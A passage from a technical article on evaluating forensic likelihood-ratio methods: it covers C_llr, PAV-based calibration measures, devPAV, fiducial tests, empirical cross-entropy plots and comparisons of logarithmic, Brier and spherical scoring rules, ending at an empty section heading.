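PAV fits its LRs using the true hypothesis for each comparison, and C_llr-min is then computed on those same comparisons. Suppose a method assigns random scores to three H1-true and three H2-true comparisons. The two classes can fall in 20 equally likely orders. In one of them, all three H1-true comparisons have the highest scores, so C_llr-min is 0 even though the scores are worthless. Only five of the orders give a C_llr-min of 1, the value uninformative scores should have. The average over all 20 is 0.72.

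C_llr-cal has the opposite error. If those random scores were LRs very close to 1, they would be almost perfectly calibrated and C_llr would be about 1, but C_llr-cal would average 0.28.

The effect is smaller in larger tests but does not vanish. In *Bi-Gaussianized calibration of likelihood ratios*, Morrison simulated LRs that were correct by construction. In a sample of 100 H1-true and 4,950 H2-true comparisons, these LRs scored 0.251, and PAV lowered the score to 0.231. The improvement of 0.020 could only come from fitting chance features of the sample. On a fresh sample, the same PAV conversion scored 0.220, worse than the 0.212 scored by the correct LRs.

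The central objection in Morrison's earlier paper, *In the context of forensic casework, are there meaningful metrics* (2021), is that measures based on PAV overfit the validation data because PAV trains and tests on the same comparisons. Morrison advises first calibrating a system on separate data, using a simple model with few adjustable numbers, and then testing it on validation data.

Brümmer answers that the evaluation's primary purpose is to document how a recogniser performed on a given set of recordings, and that predicting its performance elsewhere is a separate task. C_llr-min then correctly measures how well the best order-preserving conversion would have done on this test. This defence is sound for documenting a test, but a forensic laboratory usually wants to predict performance in the next case. For that purpose, a C_llr-cal of 0.02 from a test of moderate size may be due entirely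 to chance.

Fitting PAV on half of the comparisons and scoring it on the other half would avoid the circularity. But PAV assigns infinite LRs at the ends of the scale, so a single counterexample to one of them in the second half would make C_llr infinite.

### Overstated or understated

C_llr-cal also does not show the direction of an error. In the earlier example of evidence with a correct LR of 4, halving the LR and doubling it incurred almost the same penalty. A court would care whether the LR was understated or overstated, especially if the evidence was against the defendant.

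A graph solves much of this problem. The tester plots the logarithm of each LR from PAV against the logarithm of the reported LR. If the method is well calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal. Klomp shows how four common faults appear:

- LRs shifted towards H1 put the points below the diagonal.
- LRs shifted towards H2 put them above it.
- LRs that are too extreme in both directions produce a line flatter than the diagonal.
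- LRs that are too weak produce a steeper one.

The measure devPAV summarizes this graph in one number. *Measuring calibration of likelihood-ratio systems* (2021) introduced it as the average vertical distance between the PAV line and the diagonal, with both axes in base-10 logarithms. The average covers only the range where the LRs from PAV are neither 0 nor infinite. For the original eight comparisons, that range runs from 1/2 to 2, PAV assigns an LR of 1 throughout, and devPAV is 0.15. With the badly misleading LR, devPAV is about 0.6.

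These values are easier to interpret than bits. A devPAV of 0.6 means the reported LRs differ from the recalibrated ones by an average factor of about 4 (10^0.6). The average is over the LR scale, so a part of the scale with few comparisons counts as much as an equally long part with many. Like C_llr-cal, devPAV does not show the direction of the error and relies on PAV's fit to the test data. If a method separates the two classes perfectly, there is no finite range to average over.

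### Fiducial tests

A different approach checks the reported LRs against the definition of calibration, that the LR of the LR is the LR. Suppose 2% of H2-true comparisons have reported LRs between 10 and 100, with an average of 25. If the method is calibrated, the share of H1-true comparisons in that interval must be 25 times as large, or 50%. If the tester finds only 5% there, the method has overstated the evidence for H1 in that interval by a factor of 10.

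Hannig and Iyer (2021) turned this idea into a statistical test in *Testing for calibration discrepancy of reported likelihood ratios in forensic science*. The discrepancy for an interval is the base-10 logarithm of the observed share divided by the expected share, so in this example it is log10(0.05/0.50) = −1. A negative value means the method overstated the evidence for H1, and a positive value means it overstated the evidence for H2.

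The observed shares are uncertain because the test is finite. Fiducial inference, which derives a distribution for an unknown quantity from data without assuming a prior, measures that uncertainty. As Klomp describes it, the computer generates many versions of the two LR distributions that are compatible with the results, calculates the discrepancy for each, and draws a 95% confidence band around the median. If the band excludes 0 for some range of LRs, the tester concludes that the LRs in that range are badly calibrated. In one published example, the band showed that LRs between 10,000 and 100,000 overstated the evidence by a factor of at least 100. A 2019 NIST project tried an earlier form of the approach on LRs from open-source DNA software.

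Unlike C_llr-cal, the test shows where on the scale the LRs are wrong, in which direction and by how much. It also shows when there is too little data to decide. But it produces a band instead of a number, which makes it harder to rank methods.

### Comparing the measures

*Measuring calibration of likelihood-ratio systems* compared devPAV with three existing measures on simulated, normally distributed log LRs. One was C_llr-cal, and the other two used known properties of calibrated LRs. Calibrated LRs average 1 when H2 is true, and there is a limit to how often misleading LRs of a given strength can occur. devPAV did at least as well as the other three measures. According to Klomp, it did slightly better than C_llr-cal, while the other two did clearly worse.

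Real LRs seldom follow normal distributions, so Klomp repeated the comparison with several datasets and added a measure based on the fiducial test. To choose the best version of each measure, Klomp first ran preliminary experiments on one simulated set of calibrated LRs and eight distorted sets, which were shifted towards one hypothesis, stretched or compressed. The tests had 50, 150 or 300 H1-true comparisons and three times as many H2-true ones, with 1,000 repetitions. A good measure's values for the distorted sets should overlap little with its values for the calibrated set.

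In the final comparison, C_llr-cal was best at telling calibrated methods from badly calibrated ones, but it gave different values to different methods that were all well calibrated. devPAV was more stable between datasets and between tests of different sizes. The fiducial measure performed much like devPAV but did not work on small datasets.

A general pass mark for C_llr-cal is difficult to set because the measure is unstable. The random scores above had an average C_llr-cal of 0.28 with three comparisons per class, while Morrison's correct LRs had 0.020 in a much larger test, although neither set had a real fault. A laboratory can still use C_llr-cal to compare two versions of a method on the same data. For a fixed standard that many methods must meet, Klomp's results support using devPAV.

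### Bi-Gaussianized calibration

PAV is also a poor tool for producing the LRs that a laboratory reports in casework. Its output rises in steps, so a tiny change in a score can cause a large jump in the LR, and it gives no usable values beyond the range where the two classes overlap. Logistic regression avoids both problems, but it can only shift and stretch the log LRs, so any awkward shape in their distributions remains.

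Morrison's bi-Gaussianized calibration aims for a smooth curve that keeps the order. Its target is the pair of calibrated bell curves described earlier, which the variance of the log LR fully determines. The procedure has three stages:

1. Apply an ordinary calibration method, such as logistic regression, to the training scores and calculate the resulting C_llr.
2. Find the pair of calibrated bell curves that has the same C_llr.
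3. Combine the training scores of both classes, with equal total weight for each class, and match their percentiles to those of the combined bell curves. A score at the 70th percentile, for example, receives the log LR at the 70th percentile of the target.

The third stage does not use which hypothesis was true for each score. This information affects the result only through the variance chosen in the second stage, so the method is less prone to overfitting than PAV.

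Morrison tested the method on two simulated datasets. In the first, the scores followed bell curves of equal width. In the second, the H1-true scores had a skewed and narrower distribution. The table shows C_llr on fresh data, with logistic regression used in the first stage of the new method.

| Calibration | Equal bell curves | Skewed scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct LRs | 0.212 | 0.138 |
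| Bi-Gaussianized | 0.216 | 0.140 |
| Logistic regression | 0.213 | 0.134 |
| PAV | 0.220 | 0.137 |

By this standard, the new method offers no advantage over logistic regression. Two methods beat the correct LRs on the skewed scores, which shows how much chance still affects these figures. Morrison uses a different criterion to argue for the new method. If two systems have about the same C_llr, Morrison prefers the one whose LRs are distributed more like those of a perfectly calibrated system. The new method came closer to the target bell curves on both the skewed scores and real voice comparisons from 61 speakers.

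This counts as better calibration only if one accepts the bell curves as the standard, and they are just one example of perfect calibration among many. The earlier method that reports only 14 or 1/14 is also perfectly calibrated, though its LRs do not follow a bell curve. Morrison acknowledges that the target curves do not represent the distribution of the true LRs, which nobody can know outside a simulation.

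### More than two hypotheses

PAV sorts comparisons, so it needs a single number for each one. With three possible speakers, a method has to output a likelihood for each speaker, and the comparisons no longer have a single order to preserve. For such problems, Brümmer recalibrates only by shifting and scaling the log-likelihoods.

*The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* extends the definition of calibration to any number of hypotheses. It replaces the log LR with a vector that has one component fewer than there are hypotheses, so three speakers require two components. Bayes' rule still works by addition, now of vectors, and computing the vector of evidence from a calibrated vector still returns the same vector. As with two hypotheses, if calibrated vectors follow a multidimensional bell curve under one hypothesis, they must follow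 one under all the others, with linked parameters.

The paper uses this result to design classifiers rather than to evaluate them. A flexible model learns to convert data into vectors that follow the calibrated distributions, so a user can read the output directly as evidence for each class. With two hypotheses, those distributions reduce to the pair of bell curves that Morrison uses as a target.

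## Decision thresholds and unequal prior odds

A second derivation of C_llr adds up the mistakes people make when they act on an LR, over users with every possible combination of prior odds and error penalties. This derivation does not use surprise.

### The threshold and the effective prior

Suppose a user has to act either as if H1 were true or as if H2 were. Acting on H2 when H1 is true is a miss, with cost C_miss. Acting on H1 when H2 is true is a false alarm, with cost C_fa. As before, acting on H1 has the lower expected cost if the posterior odds are at least the ratio of the costs, C_fa/C_miss, so the user should act on H1 if

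LR ≥ (C_fa / C_miss) / prior odds

With prior odds of 1 to 99 and misses ten times as costly as false alarms, the threshold is (1/10) / (1/99) = 9.9.

The prior and the two costs affect this threshold only through one number, the effective prior odds:

effective prior odds = prior odds × C_miss / C_fa

In the example, the effective odds are 10 to 99, so this user should make the same decisions as someone who has prior odds of 10 to 99 and considers both mistakes equally serious. Expressed as a probability, these odds are the effective prior, here 10/109 or about 0.092.

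These are the settings that NIST used in its speaker recognition evaluations until 2008. Its detection cost function is

detection cost = P(H1) × C_miss × miss rate + P(H2) × C_fa × false-alarm rate

where the miss rate is the share of H1-true comparisons that end in a miss and the false-alarm rate is the share of H2-true comparisons that end in a false alarm. P(H1) is a prior that NIST chose, not the proportion in the test set. For 2010 NIST made the costs equal and lowered the prior to 0.001, which raised the threshold from 9.9 to 999. According to Brümmer and de Villiers, participants were at first at a loss as to how to calibrate their systems for this setting, and the evaluator underestimated how many comparisons the test would need.

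Replacing the three settings by the effective prior p, with both costs equal to 1, only divides the detection cost by a constant (1.09 for the old settings). The ranking of methods stays the same. What remains is an ordinary error rate:

error rate = p × miss rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

Both rates depend on p, because the user's threshold is (1 − p)/p.

### Adding up the errors

Each value of p represents one kind of user. Integrating the error rate over x, the natural logarithm of the effective prior odds, from minus infinity to infinity covers every kind.

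Take a single comparison in which H1 is true. A user with log odds x has a threshold of e^−x, and so misses H1 if the LR is below e^−x, which means that x is below −ln LR. A miss counts in the error rate with weight p, which equals e^x/(1 + e^x). The total over all users is

∫ e^x/(1 + e^x) dx, from −∞ to −ln LR

The integrand is the derivative of ln(1 + e^x), which is 0 at the lower end of the range. The integral is therefore

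**ln(1 + 1/LR)**

If H2 is true, users with x at or above −ln LR are mistaken, and each mistake has weight 1 − p. The same steps then give a penalty of ln(1 + LR). These are the same penalties as in the information-theoretic derivation, apart from the unit.

The threatening phone call has an LR of 20. If the speakers are the same, only users with effective odds below 1 to 20 would miss the match, and their errors add up to ln 1.05, or 0.05. If the speakers are different, all users with effective odds above 1 to 20 would wrongly declare a match, and their errors add up to ln 21, or 3.04.

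The area for a whole test is the average of ln(1 + 1/LR) over the H1-true comparisons plus the average of ln(1 + LR) over the H2-true ones. A method that always reports an LR of 1 has an area of 2 ln 2, about 1.39. C_llr is the area divided by 2 ln 2, so this method has a C_llr of 1.

The range of possible prior odds also explains the infinite penalty for a wrong certainty. An LR of 0 when H1 is true misleads every user, including those who were already almost sure of H1. Because the log odds scale has no upper limit, there are infinitely many such users, and each adds nearly one whole error to the total.

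*Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* correctly calls C_llr application-independent because it integrates over priors and costs. The integral gives equal weight to equal steps in log odds, but users with extreme effective odds contribute little to it because they are nearly always right without any evidence. For the method that always reports 1, half the integral comes from users with effective odds between 1 to 2.4 and 2.4 to 1, and 90% from those between 1 to 14 and 14 to 1. Users with odds below 1 to 1,000 account for less than a thousandth.

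### Plotting the error rate

The tester can plot the method's error rate against the effective prior log odds, so that the area under the curve is proportional to C_llr. A second curve shows the error rate for a method that always reports an LR of 1. Its users act on whichever hypothesis is more probable beforehand, so their error rate is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which peaks at 50% for even odds and falls on both sides. A third curve shows the error rate after the method's LRs are recalibrated by PAV, and the area under it is proportional to C_llr-min.

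The third curve peaks at the equal error rate, if the tester interpolates that rate suitably. Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021) use this to answer the question in their title, *Out of a Hundred Trials, How Many Errors Does Your Speaker Verifier Make?*, which they say vendors and researchers usually sidestep. With perfect calibration, the error rate cannot exceed the smallest of the equal error rate, P(H1) and P(H2). If a system has an equal error rate of 5% and 1% of callers are the person sought, a user can expect at most one error in a hundred trials. But always answering "different speakers" would achieve that too, so a low error rate may only mean that the task was easy.

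At low priors all three curves lie close to the bottom of the graph, which makes faults hard to see. Brümmer and de Villiers therefore divide the error rate by that of the method that always reports 1. For a threshold t above 1, the result is

miss rate + t × false-alarm rate

The Dutch procedure for limiting LRs keeps this same cost below 1. Where the curve is above 1, the user would make fewer errors without the method.

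### Users who lose from a method with a good score

In the earlier contest example, an honest laboratory reported correct LRs of 100 or 1/100, and a rival exaggerated them to 1,600 or 1/1,600. The honest laboratory's expected C_llr was 0.080 and the rival's was 0.106, both excellent. The table shows how many errors to expect in 100,000 comparisons if both kinds of error are equally serious.

| Prior odds | Prior alone | Correct LRs | Exaggerated LRs |
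| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1 | 50,000 | 990 | 990 |
| 1 to 50 | 1,961 | 990 | 990 |
| 1 to 200 | 498 | 498 | 990 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 990 |
| 1 to 5,000 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

At prior odds of 1 to 1,000, a correct LR of 100 is too weak to change anyone's decision, so users of the correct LRs do as well as they would with the prior alone. An exaggerated LR of 1,600 does change the decision, and its users make about ten times as many errors as they would without the evidence. At prior odds of 1 to 5,000, even an LR of 1,600 is too weak to change the decision, so the exaggeration does no harm.

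*Calculating LRs for presence of body fluids from mRNA assay data* (2022) states that any system with a C_llr below 1 will improve decision making, which is true for the total over all users but not always for each user. Decisions can get worse even for users who have even prior odds and consider both kinds of error equally serious. Suppose a method reports very weak misleading LRs, of 1.01 or 1/1.01, in 60% of comparisons and strong correct ones in the rest. Its C_llr is about 0.60, yet these users would be wrong 60% of the time, compared with 50% if they tossed a coin.

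Real systems have the same kind of fault. Brümmer treated the raw scores of a typical speaker detector, tested on about a hundred thousand comparisons, as log LRs. The scores helped users whose effective odds were above about 1 to 7, but users with lower odds would have done better without the detector.

Overstating the evidence causes this harm, but understating it does not. In a simulation by Brümmer and de Villiers, several distorted versions of the correct LRs did worse than the prior alone at some odds, but a version with all the log LRs halved never did. This holds for any set of correct LRs, because halving the log LR means reporting the square root of the LR. A user with a threshold t above 1 then acts on H1 only if the correct LR is at least t², which is more than the t needed to justify the action. For thresholds below 1, the same argument applies to H2. Users miss some opportunities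 to benefit from the evidence, but they never make a decision that is worse on average than the one they would have made without it.

### Empirical cross-entropy

The error-rate plot treats a user as someone with a single threshold. Ramos and colleagues instead keep the logarithmic penalty and repeat the calculation of C_llr at other prior odds. Writing O for the prior odds, their empirical cross-entropy (ECE) is

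ECE = P(H1) × (1/N1) Σ log2(1 + 1/(LR × O)) + P(H2) × (1/N2) Σ log2(1 + LR × O)

where the first sum again runs over the H1-true comparisons and the second over the H2-true ones. At even odds, O is 1, both probabilities are 1/2, and ECE equals C_llr.

An ECE plot has the base-10 logarithm of the prior odds on the horizontal axis and three curves:

- The solid curve is the ECE of the method's LRs.
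- The dashed curve is the ECE after recalibration by PAV, so the gap between it and the solid curve is the loss from poor calibration.
- The dotted curve belongs to a neutral method, which always reports an LR of 1. Its height is the entropy of the prior, which peaks at even odds and falls away towards the edges.

If the solid curve rises above the dotted one at some prior odds, using the method at those odds is worse than leaving the evidence out. Ramos and colleagues want laboratories to validate a method only if this happens nowhere on the plot. To choose between two methods, a laboratory should take the one with the lower curve at the odds that apply in the case. If the curves cross and nobody has stated the odds, they suggest evaluating the evidence with both methods and telling the court that this was done.

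They also use the plot to find individual bad results. In an artificial test with 1,000 comparisons of each kind, the solid curve rose above the dotted one at low prior odds, and they traced this to one H2-true comparison by examining each LR's contribution. Such errors are easier to see at low prior odds. A single misleading LR of ten million among 1,000 H2-true comparisons adds only 0.012 to C_llr, which is easy to overlook. At prior odds of 1 to 1,000, it adds 0.013 bits to ECE, more than the neutral method's entire ECE of 0.011.

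Vergeer (2026), in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*, trained a model of 18 chemical elements in casework glass by minimising C_llr directly. The run chosen as typical of the 21 runs had a C_llr of 0.0225 on new data, of which poor calibration accounted for only 0.007. But on the ECE plot it did worse than the neutral method at prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and below, because it gave strong LRs for a common source to a few pairs of fragments from different panes. Odds that low are plausible if a fragment could have come from any of several thousand windows.

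### Training for particular users

When a straight line converts scores into log LRs, the prior used to weight the classes in training determines which users the line suits best. Brümmer and George Doddington varied the scoring rule as well as the prior in *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules*. With the logarithmic rule, the average penalty minimised in training is the ECE at the chosen prior, apart from the choice of unit.

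Lowering the prior shifts the logarithmic rule's weight toward higher LR thresholds. The peak moves only half as far as the prior log odds, and the weight spreads out. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the peak is at an LR threshold of about 32 rather than 1,000. Rules that give less weight to extreme thresholds follow the prior more closely.

Brümmer and Doddington trained calibrations on about 120 million scores from one recogniser and tested them on about 80 million comparisons from NIST's 2012 evaluation. The test measured costs at LR thresholds of about 99 and 999. Two of the alternative rules gave lower costs than the logarithmic rule, and their results depended less on the exact training prior. The calibration line trained with the logarithmic rule fitted better at lower thresholds, which the test did not measure. A third alternative, which gives more weight to extreme thresholds, did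 very badly because it is vulnerable to outliers.

They warn that the advantage may not carry over to small training sets, other recognisers or other thresholds. The breadth of the logarithmic rule can also help prevent overfitting when a model has many parameters.

### Scoring ordinary forecasts

Many forecasters report a probability instead of an LR. To score their forecasts with C_llr, an evaluator has to remove the base rate (the frequency of the event before considering any specific evidence) by dividing the forecast odds by the base-rate odds.

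Suppose it rains on 10% of days and a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. The forecast odds are 3 to 7 and the base-rate odds are 1 to 9, so

LR = (3/7) / (1/9) = 3.9

Where it rains on 10% of days, a 30% forecast is evidence for rain, even though dry weather is still more likely. The C_llr penalty is 0.33 bits if it rains and 2.28 bits if it stays dry. Applying the logarithmic penalty directly to the forecast probability would give 1.74 bits for rain and 0.51 bits for a dry day.

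The conversion makes forecasters in different places easier to compare, because anyone who just repeats the local base rate gets an LR of 1. It also lets people reuse a forecast where the base rate is different. If a diagnostic program gives a patient a 30% chance of a disease in a clinic where 10% of patients have it, the same findings would mean a 72% chance in a clinic where 40% do.

This reuse depends on the assumption that although the disease may be more or less common in different places, the pattern of findings among patients who have it is the same everywhere, as is the pattern among patients who don't. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) call this label shift in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, and consider it reasonable when the findings are effects of the disease. It is less suitable when the outcome follows from the measured features, as in many predictions of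 how long a patient will survive.

Removing the base rate can also hide a forecaster's mistake about it. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, but a forecaster believes the figure is 10% and reports that every day. If the evaluator divides the forecast odds by the odds implied by the forecaster's own base rate, C_llr is 1 and doesn't reflect the mistake. If the evaluator uses the true base rate, every LR is 0.44 and C_llr is 1.12. The evaluator has to decide whether knowing the base rate is part of the skill being tested.

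Weighting the classes equally also means that, if it rains on 10% of days, each rainy day counts nine times as much as each dry day. That may suit someone who wants to know how informative the forecasts are, but a farmer who faces the actual mix of days would learn more from the penalty on the original probabilities.

For medical use, Flores and colleagues average a version of the logarithmic score over a limited range of base rates that a hospital could plausibly see. They also let a missed diagnosis count more or less than a false one. A program then needs to be well calibrated only for the decisions that arise within that range.

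### Even odds in a criminal court

C_llr seems a poor fit for criminal law because courts do not start from even odds, and most legal systems regard convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one. In *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026), H1 is the prosecution's hypothesis that one person wrote both texts, and C_llr gives same-author and different-author comparisons equal weight. An LR of 1/100 when the accusation is true therefore receives the same penalty as an LR of 100 when it is false.

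The usual reply is that the court should set the prior, so an examiner should not build one into the evidence, even one that favours the defendant. C_llr uses even prior odds only to grade the method, and they are not part of the evidence given to the court. The correct LR has the lowest expected penalty whatever prior the evaluator uses for grading.

This answers the objection for correct LRs, but real methods report imperfect ones, and then the choice of prior affects which method looks better. The laboratory that exaggerated 100 to 1,600 has a C_llr of 0.106, which is better than the 0.21 of a laboratory whose weaker evidence always yields correct LRs of 30 or 1/30. But a court with effective odds of 1 to 1,000 should prefer the second laboratory, because its LRs never lead to more errors than the prior alone, while the first laboratory's LRs lead to ten times as many. Such odds are realistic,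 since 100 possible callers and a false conviction ten times as bad as a false acquittal give effective odds of 1 to 990.

A laboratory that relied on C_llr alone would therefore still be choosing a prior that mostly represents users near even odds. Grading at prior odds of 1 to 990 would suit this court but not others. The ECE plot avoids the choice and should accompany any C_llr offered in support of a forensic method, although it does not rank two methods overall when their curves cross.

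Many criminal cases belong at its far left, where there are too few data to estimate error rates reliably. Brümmer and de Villiers follow Doddington's rule of thumb that an error rate needs at least 30 observed errors of each kind to be trustworthy. With calibrated LRs and a threshold of 990, at most one H2-true comparison in 990 produces a false alarm, so a laboratory would need about 30,000 such comparisons to observe 30 false alarms.

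## Comparison with the Brier score and other scoring rules

An evaluator can replace the logarithmic penalty in C_llr with another scoring rule and keep everything else, including the even prior odds. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, credit the two best-known rules to Glenn Brier, who proposed a squared penalty in 1950, and I. J. Good, who proposed the logarithmic one in 1952. The two rules give similar results for most LRs but very different results for badly misleading ones.

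### Four penalties on one scale

Let p be the probability that a user with even prior odds gives to the true hypothesis after hearing the LR. If H1 is true, p is LR/(1 + LR). The four penalties are:

- logarithmic: −log2 p
- Brier, or quadratic: (1 − p)²
- spherical: 1 − p/√(p² + (1 − p)²)
- zero-one: 0 if p is above 1/2, 1 if it is below, and 1/2 if it is exactly 1/2, where the user has to toss a coin

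Multiplying a rule by a positive constant does not change which reports it favours, so the rules can share a scale on which an LR of 1 receives a penalty of 1 and certainty in the truth receives 0. This requires multiplying the Brier penalty by 4, the spherical penalty by 3.41 and the zero-one penalty by 2. In *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, Bickel (2007) reverses this scale, giving 1 to perfect knowledge and 0 to ignorance. He finds it hard to justify any scale on which the rules give different scores in those two cases.

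| LR when H1 is true | Logarithmic | Brier | Spherical | Zero-one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1.58 | 1.78 | 1.89 | 2 |
| 1/100 | 6.66 | 3.92 | 3.38 | 2 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 19.93 | 4.00 | 3.41 | 2 |

The logarithmic penalty is the lowest of the four for a mildly misleading LR of 1/2, but the highest for an LR of 1/100. It keeps growing as the LR becomes more misleading, whereas the rescaled Brier penalty cannot exceed 4 and the rescaled spherical penalty cannot exceed 3.41. When the LR falls from 1/100 to one in a million, the logarithmic penalty triples, while the Brier penalty rises by only 2%.

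Bickel points out that with two possible outcomes, the logarithmic, quadratic and spherical rules always rank single forecasts in the same order, because each penalty falls as p, the probability given to the actual outcome, rises. The rules can rank methods differently only because a method's score is an average, and whether one large penalty outweighs many small ones depends on the rule.

### The eight comparisons rescored

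The earlier test had LRs of 100, 10, 2 and 1/2 when H1 was true, and their inverses when H2 was true. The table shows new scores for this test and some variants of it.

| LRs | Error rate | C_llr | Brier | Spherical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original eight | 25% | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| One misleading 1/2 becomes 1/100 | 25% | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| The same LR becomes one in a million | 25% | 2.87 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
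| Every LR is 1.1 or 1/1.1, always on the right side | 0% | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

In the first row, the three strictly proper rules almost agree. In the second row, C_llr is worse than it would be for a method that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1, but the Brier and spherical scores are still clearly better than that method's. The error rate does not change.

The ranking of the methods also changes. The method with the badly misleading LR scores worse than the method in the last row, which gives very weak LRs, under C_llr but better under the Brier and spherical scores.

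Under the bounded rules, a method that always claims certainty can make errors and still appear better than no evidence. Its rescaled Brier score is 4 times its error rate, so by that score it appears better as long as it is wrong less than 25% of the time. The limit is 29% for the spherical rule and 50% for the zero-one rule. Under the logarithmic rule, a single error makes the score infinite.

Differences this large are not typical. Bickel compared the rules on five years of midterm exams in a decision analysis course at Stanford, where 1,030 students assigned probabilities to four possible answers for each of 15 questions. The total scores under the quadratic and logarithmic rules had a rank correlation of 0.991 (1 would mean identical rankings). The students knew that the logarithmic rule would determine their marks, which gave them a reason to avoid probabilities near zero. The decision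 analyst Staël von Holstein ran an older experiment to test the quadratic rule. In it, 72 people forecast share prices with five possible outcomes, and the correlation between the same two rules was 0.864.

### Which users each rule represents

As explained with the PAV theorem, every regular proper rule for a two-way question is a weighted mixture of decision errors at different thresholds, so the rules differ only in the weights. Gneiting and Raftery state this as a theorem and credit it to the statistician Mark Schervish.

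Consider a user who acts on H1 if its probability is at least η. This is the right threshold if a false alarm costs η and a miss costs 1 − η. Let w(η) be the weight given to such users and q the probability of H1 that they receive. The penalties are

- if H1 is true: ∫ (1 − η) w(η) dη, from q to 1
- if H2 is true: ∫ η w(η) dη, from 0 to q

If w is 1 everywhere, the integrals are (1 − q)²/2 and q²/2, which is the Brier rule up to a constant factor. If w is 1/(η(1 − η)), they are −ln q and −ln(1 − q), which is the logarithmic rule. A small step dη in probability is a step of dη/(η(1 − η)) in log odds, so the logarithmic rule spreads its weight evenly over log odds, whereas the Brier rule spreads it evenly over probabilities.

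At even prior odds, a probability threshold of 10/11 corresponds to an LR threshold of 10. The next table shows how much of the Brier rule's total weight falls on each tenfold range of LR thresholds. The logarithmic rule gives all four ranges the same weight.

| LR needed before acting on H1 | Share of the Brier rule's weight |
| --- | --- |
| 1 to 10 | 41% |
| 10 to 100 | 8% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.9% |
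| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.09% |

(The matching ranges below 1 have the same shares.)

This explains the ceiling on the Brier penalty. Suppose H1 is true and the reported LR falls from 1/100 to one in a million. The only additional users who make the wrong decision have thresholds between about 0.0001% and 1%, so they would act on H1 unless it were extremely improbable. They have 1% of the weight under the Brier rule, so the penalty barely rises. On the log odds scale, their thresholds span four tenfold steps, each of which adds 3.3 bits to the logarithmic penalty.

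The spherical rule gives the middle of the probability scale somewhat more weight than the Brier rule does, and its weight at a threshold of 1/2 is 2.8 times its weight near 0 or 1. The zero-one rule puts all its weight on 1/2. A rule can also put its weight on a few separate thresholds. Weight on only 5% and 95%, for example, would represent the anthropologists who leave a bone unclassified between those probabilities. Brümmer notes that a rule can be strictly proper only if it leaves no gaps between the thresholds it weights. Gneiting and Raftery state the condition as positive weight on every interval of thresholds, however short.

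The weights given for a scoring rule depend on the costs that go with them, and some of the literature uses different costs from those used here. Brümmer and du Preez set the cost of a miss at 1/η and that of a false alarm at 1/(1 − η). In their formulas, which the account of the PAV theorem used, the logarithmic rule has a flat weighting and the Brier rule's weighting falls to zero at both ends. The rules are the same, because the weights offset the difference in costs. At a threshold of 99%, for example, their costs are about 101 times those used here, so the weight has to be about 101 times smaller to give the same penalty.

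### Arguments for the logarithmic rule

One argument for logarithmic penalties is that they match how independent pieces of evidence combine. Good called the log LR the weight of evidence, and the weights of independent pieces add up. The logarithmic penalty for an LR when it is misleading exceeds its penalty when it is right by log2 LR, so this gap adds up in exactly the same way. The gap is 3.32 bits for an LR of 10 and 6.64 bits for two independent LRs of 10, which combine to 100. For the rescaled Brier rule the gaps are 3.27 and 3.92, so the second piece of evidence seems to count for much less than the first.

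The logarithmic rule also matches how a Bayesian would choose between two methods. The product of the probabilities that a method gave to the truth in each comparison is the probability it assigned to the test results as a whole. The ratio of two methods' products is a Bayes factor, the LR for one method against the other. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums of penalties, so with equal numbers of H1-true and H2-true comparisons, the base-2 logarithm of that ratio is the difference in C_llr times the number of comparisons.

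In the table of rescored tests, the timid method has a C_llr of 0.93 and the method with the misleading 1/100 has 1.21. Over eight comparisons the difference is 2.25 bits, so the results were 4.8 times as probable under the timid method. The second method nevertheless has the better Brier score. Bickel describes the logarithmic rule as the only scoring rule consistent with using Bayes factors to update the weights given to different experts.

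Another advantage of C_llr is that it is measured in bits, so 1 − C_llr is the information gained. For a calibrated method, the rescaled Brier score can also be interpreted, as the share of the outcome's initial variance that remains once the LR is known. This interpretation fails for uncalibrated methods, whereas C_llr is still the user's average surprise even when the LRs are too large or too small.

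Attitudes to risk also matter when the expert is a person rather than software. A proper rule encourages honesty only if the expert wants the best expected score, and someone who dislikes risk will hedge towards 50% to avoid a very bad result. In one calculation that Bickel cites, an expert with a particular aversion to risk, scored by the quadratic rule, does best to report 64% when she believes 90%. Bickel compared the three rules for a common model of risk aversion and found that the distortion was often small, and in many situations smallest under the logarithmic rule.

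Brümmer argues for the logarithmic rule as the default by comparing it with other rules in a family whose weights, in his normalisation, are proportional to (η(1 − η))^γ. The Brier rule has γ = 1 and the logarithmic rule γ = 0. At γ = −1/2, the penalty when H1 is true is 1/√LR, the function that boosting, a machine-learning technique, in effect minimises. This rule is even harsher than the logarithmic rule, with penalties of 10 for an LR of 1/100 and 1,000 for an LR of one in a million. As γ grows without limit, the rule approaches zero-one error.

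He then argues that a rule should not exclude users who face extreme consequences, because real decisions can have arbitrarily bad ones. In his normalisation, this rules out every positive γ, including the Brier rule. A rule should also put as little weight as possible on extreme thresholds, where test data are scarce and error rates are unreliable. Together these conditions lead to γ = 0, the largest value the first condition allows. He adds that unbounded rules tend to produce convex training problems, which are easier to solve, while the Brier rule tends to produce non-convex ones.

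The first condition is less neutral than it appears, because it depends on how the costs are normalised. With the costs used in the previous section, the Brier rule gives extreme thresholds as much weight as any others. Its penalties are bounded under any normalisation, so the argument depends on whether a wrong claim of certainty should carry an unlimited penalty. It probably should if someone will multiply the LR by unknown prior odds. Brümmer claims only that the logarithmic rule is "a sensible default choice" when there is no good reason to prefer another.

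### Arguments against it

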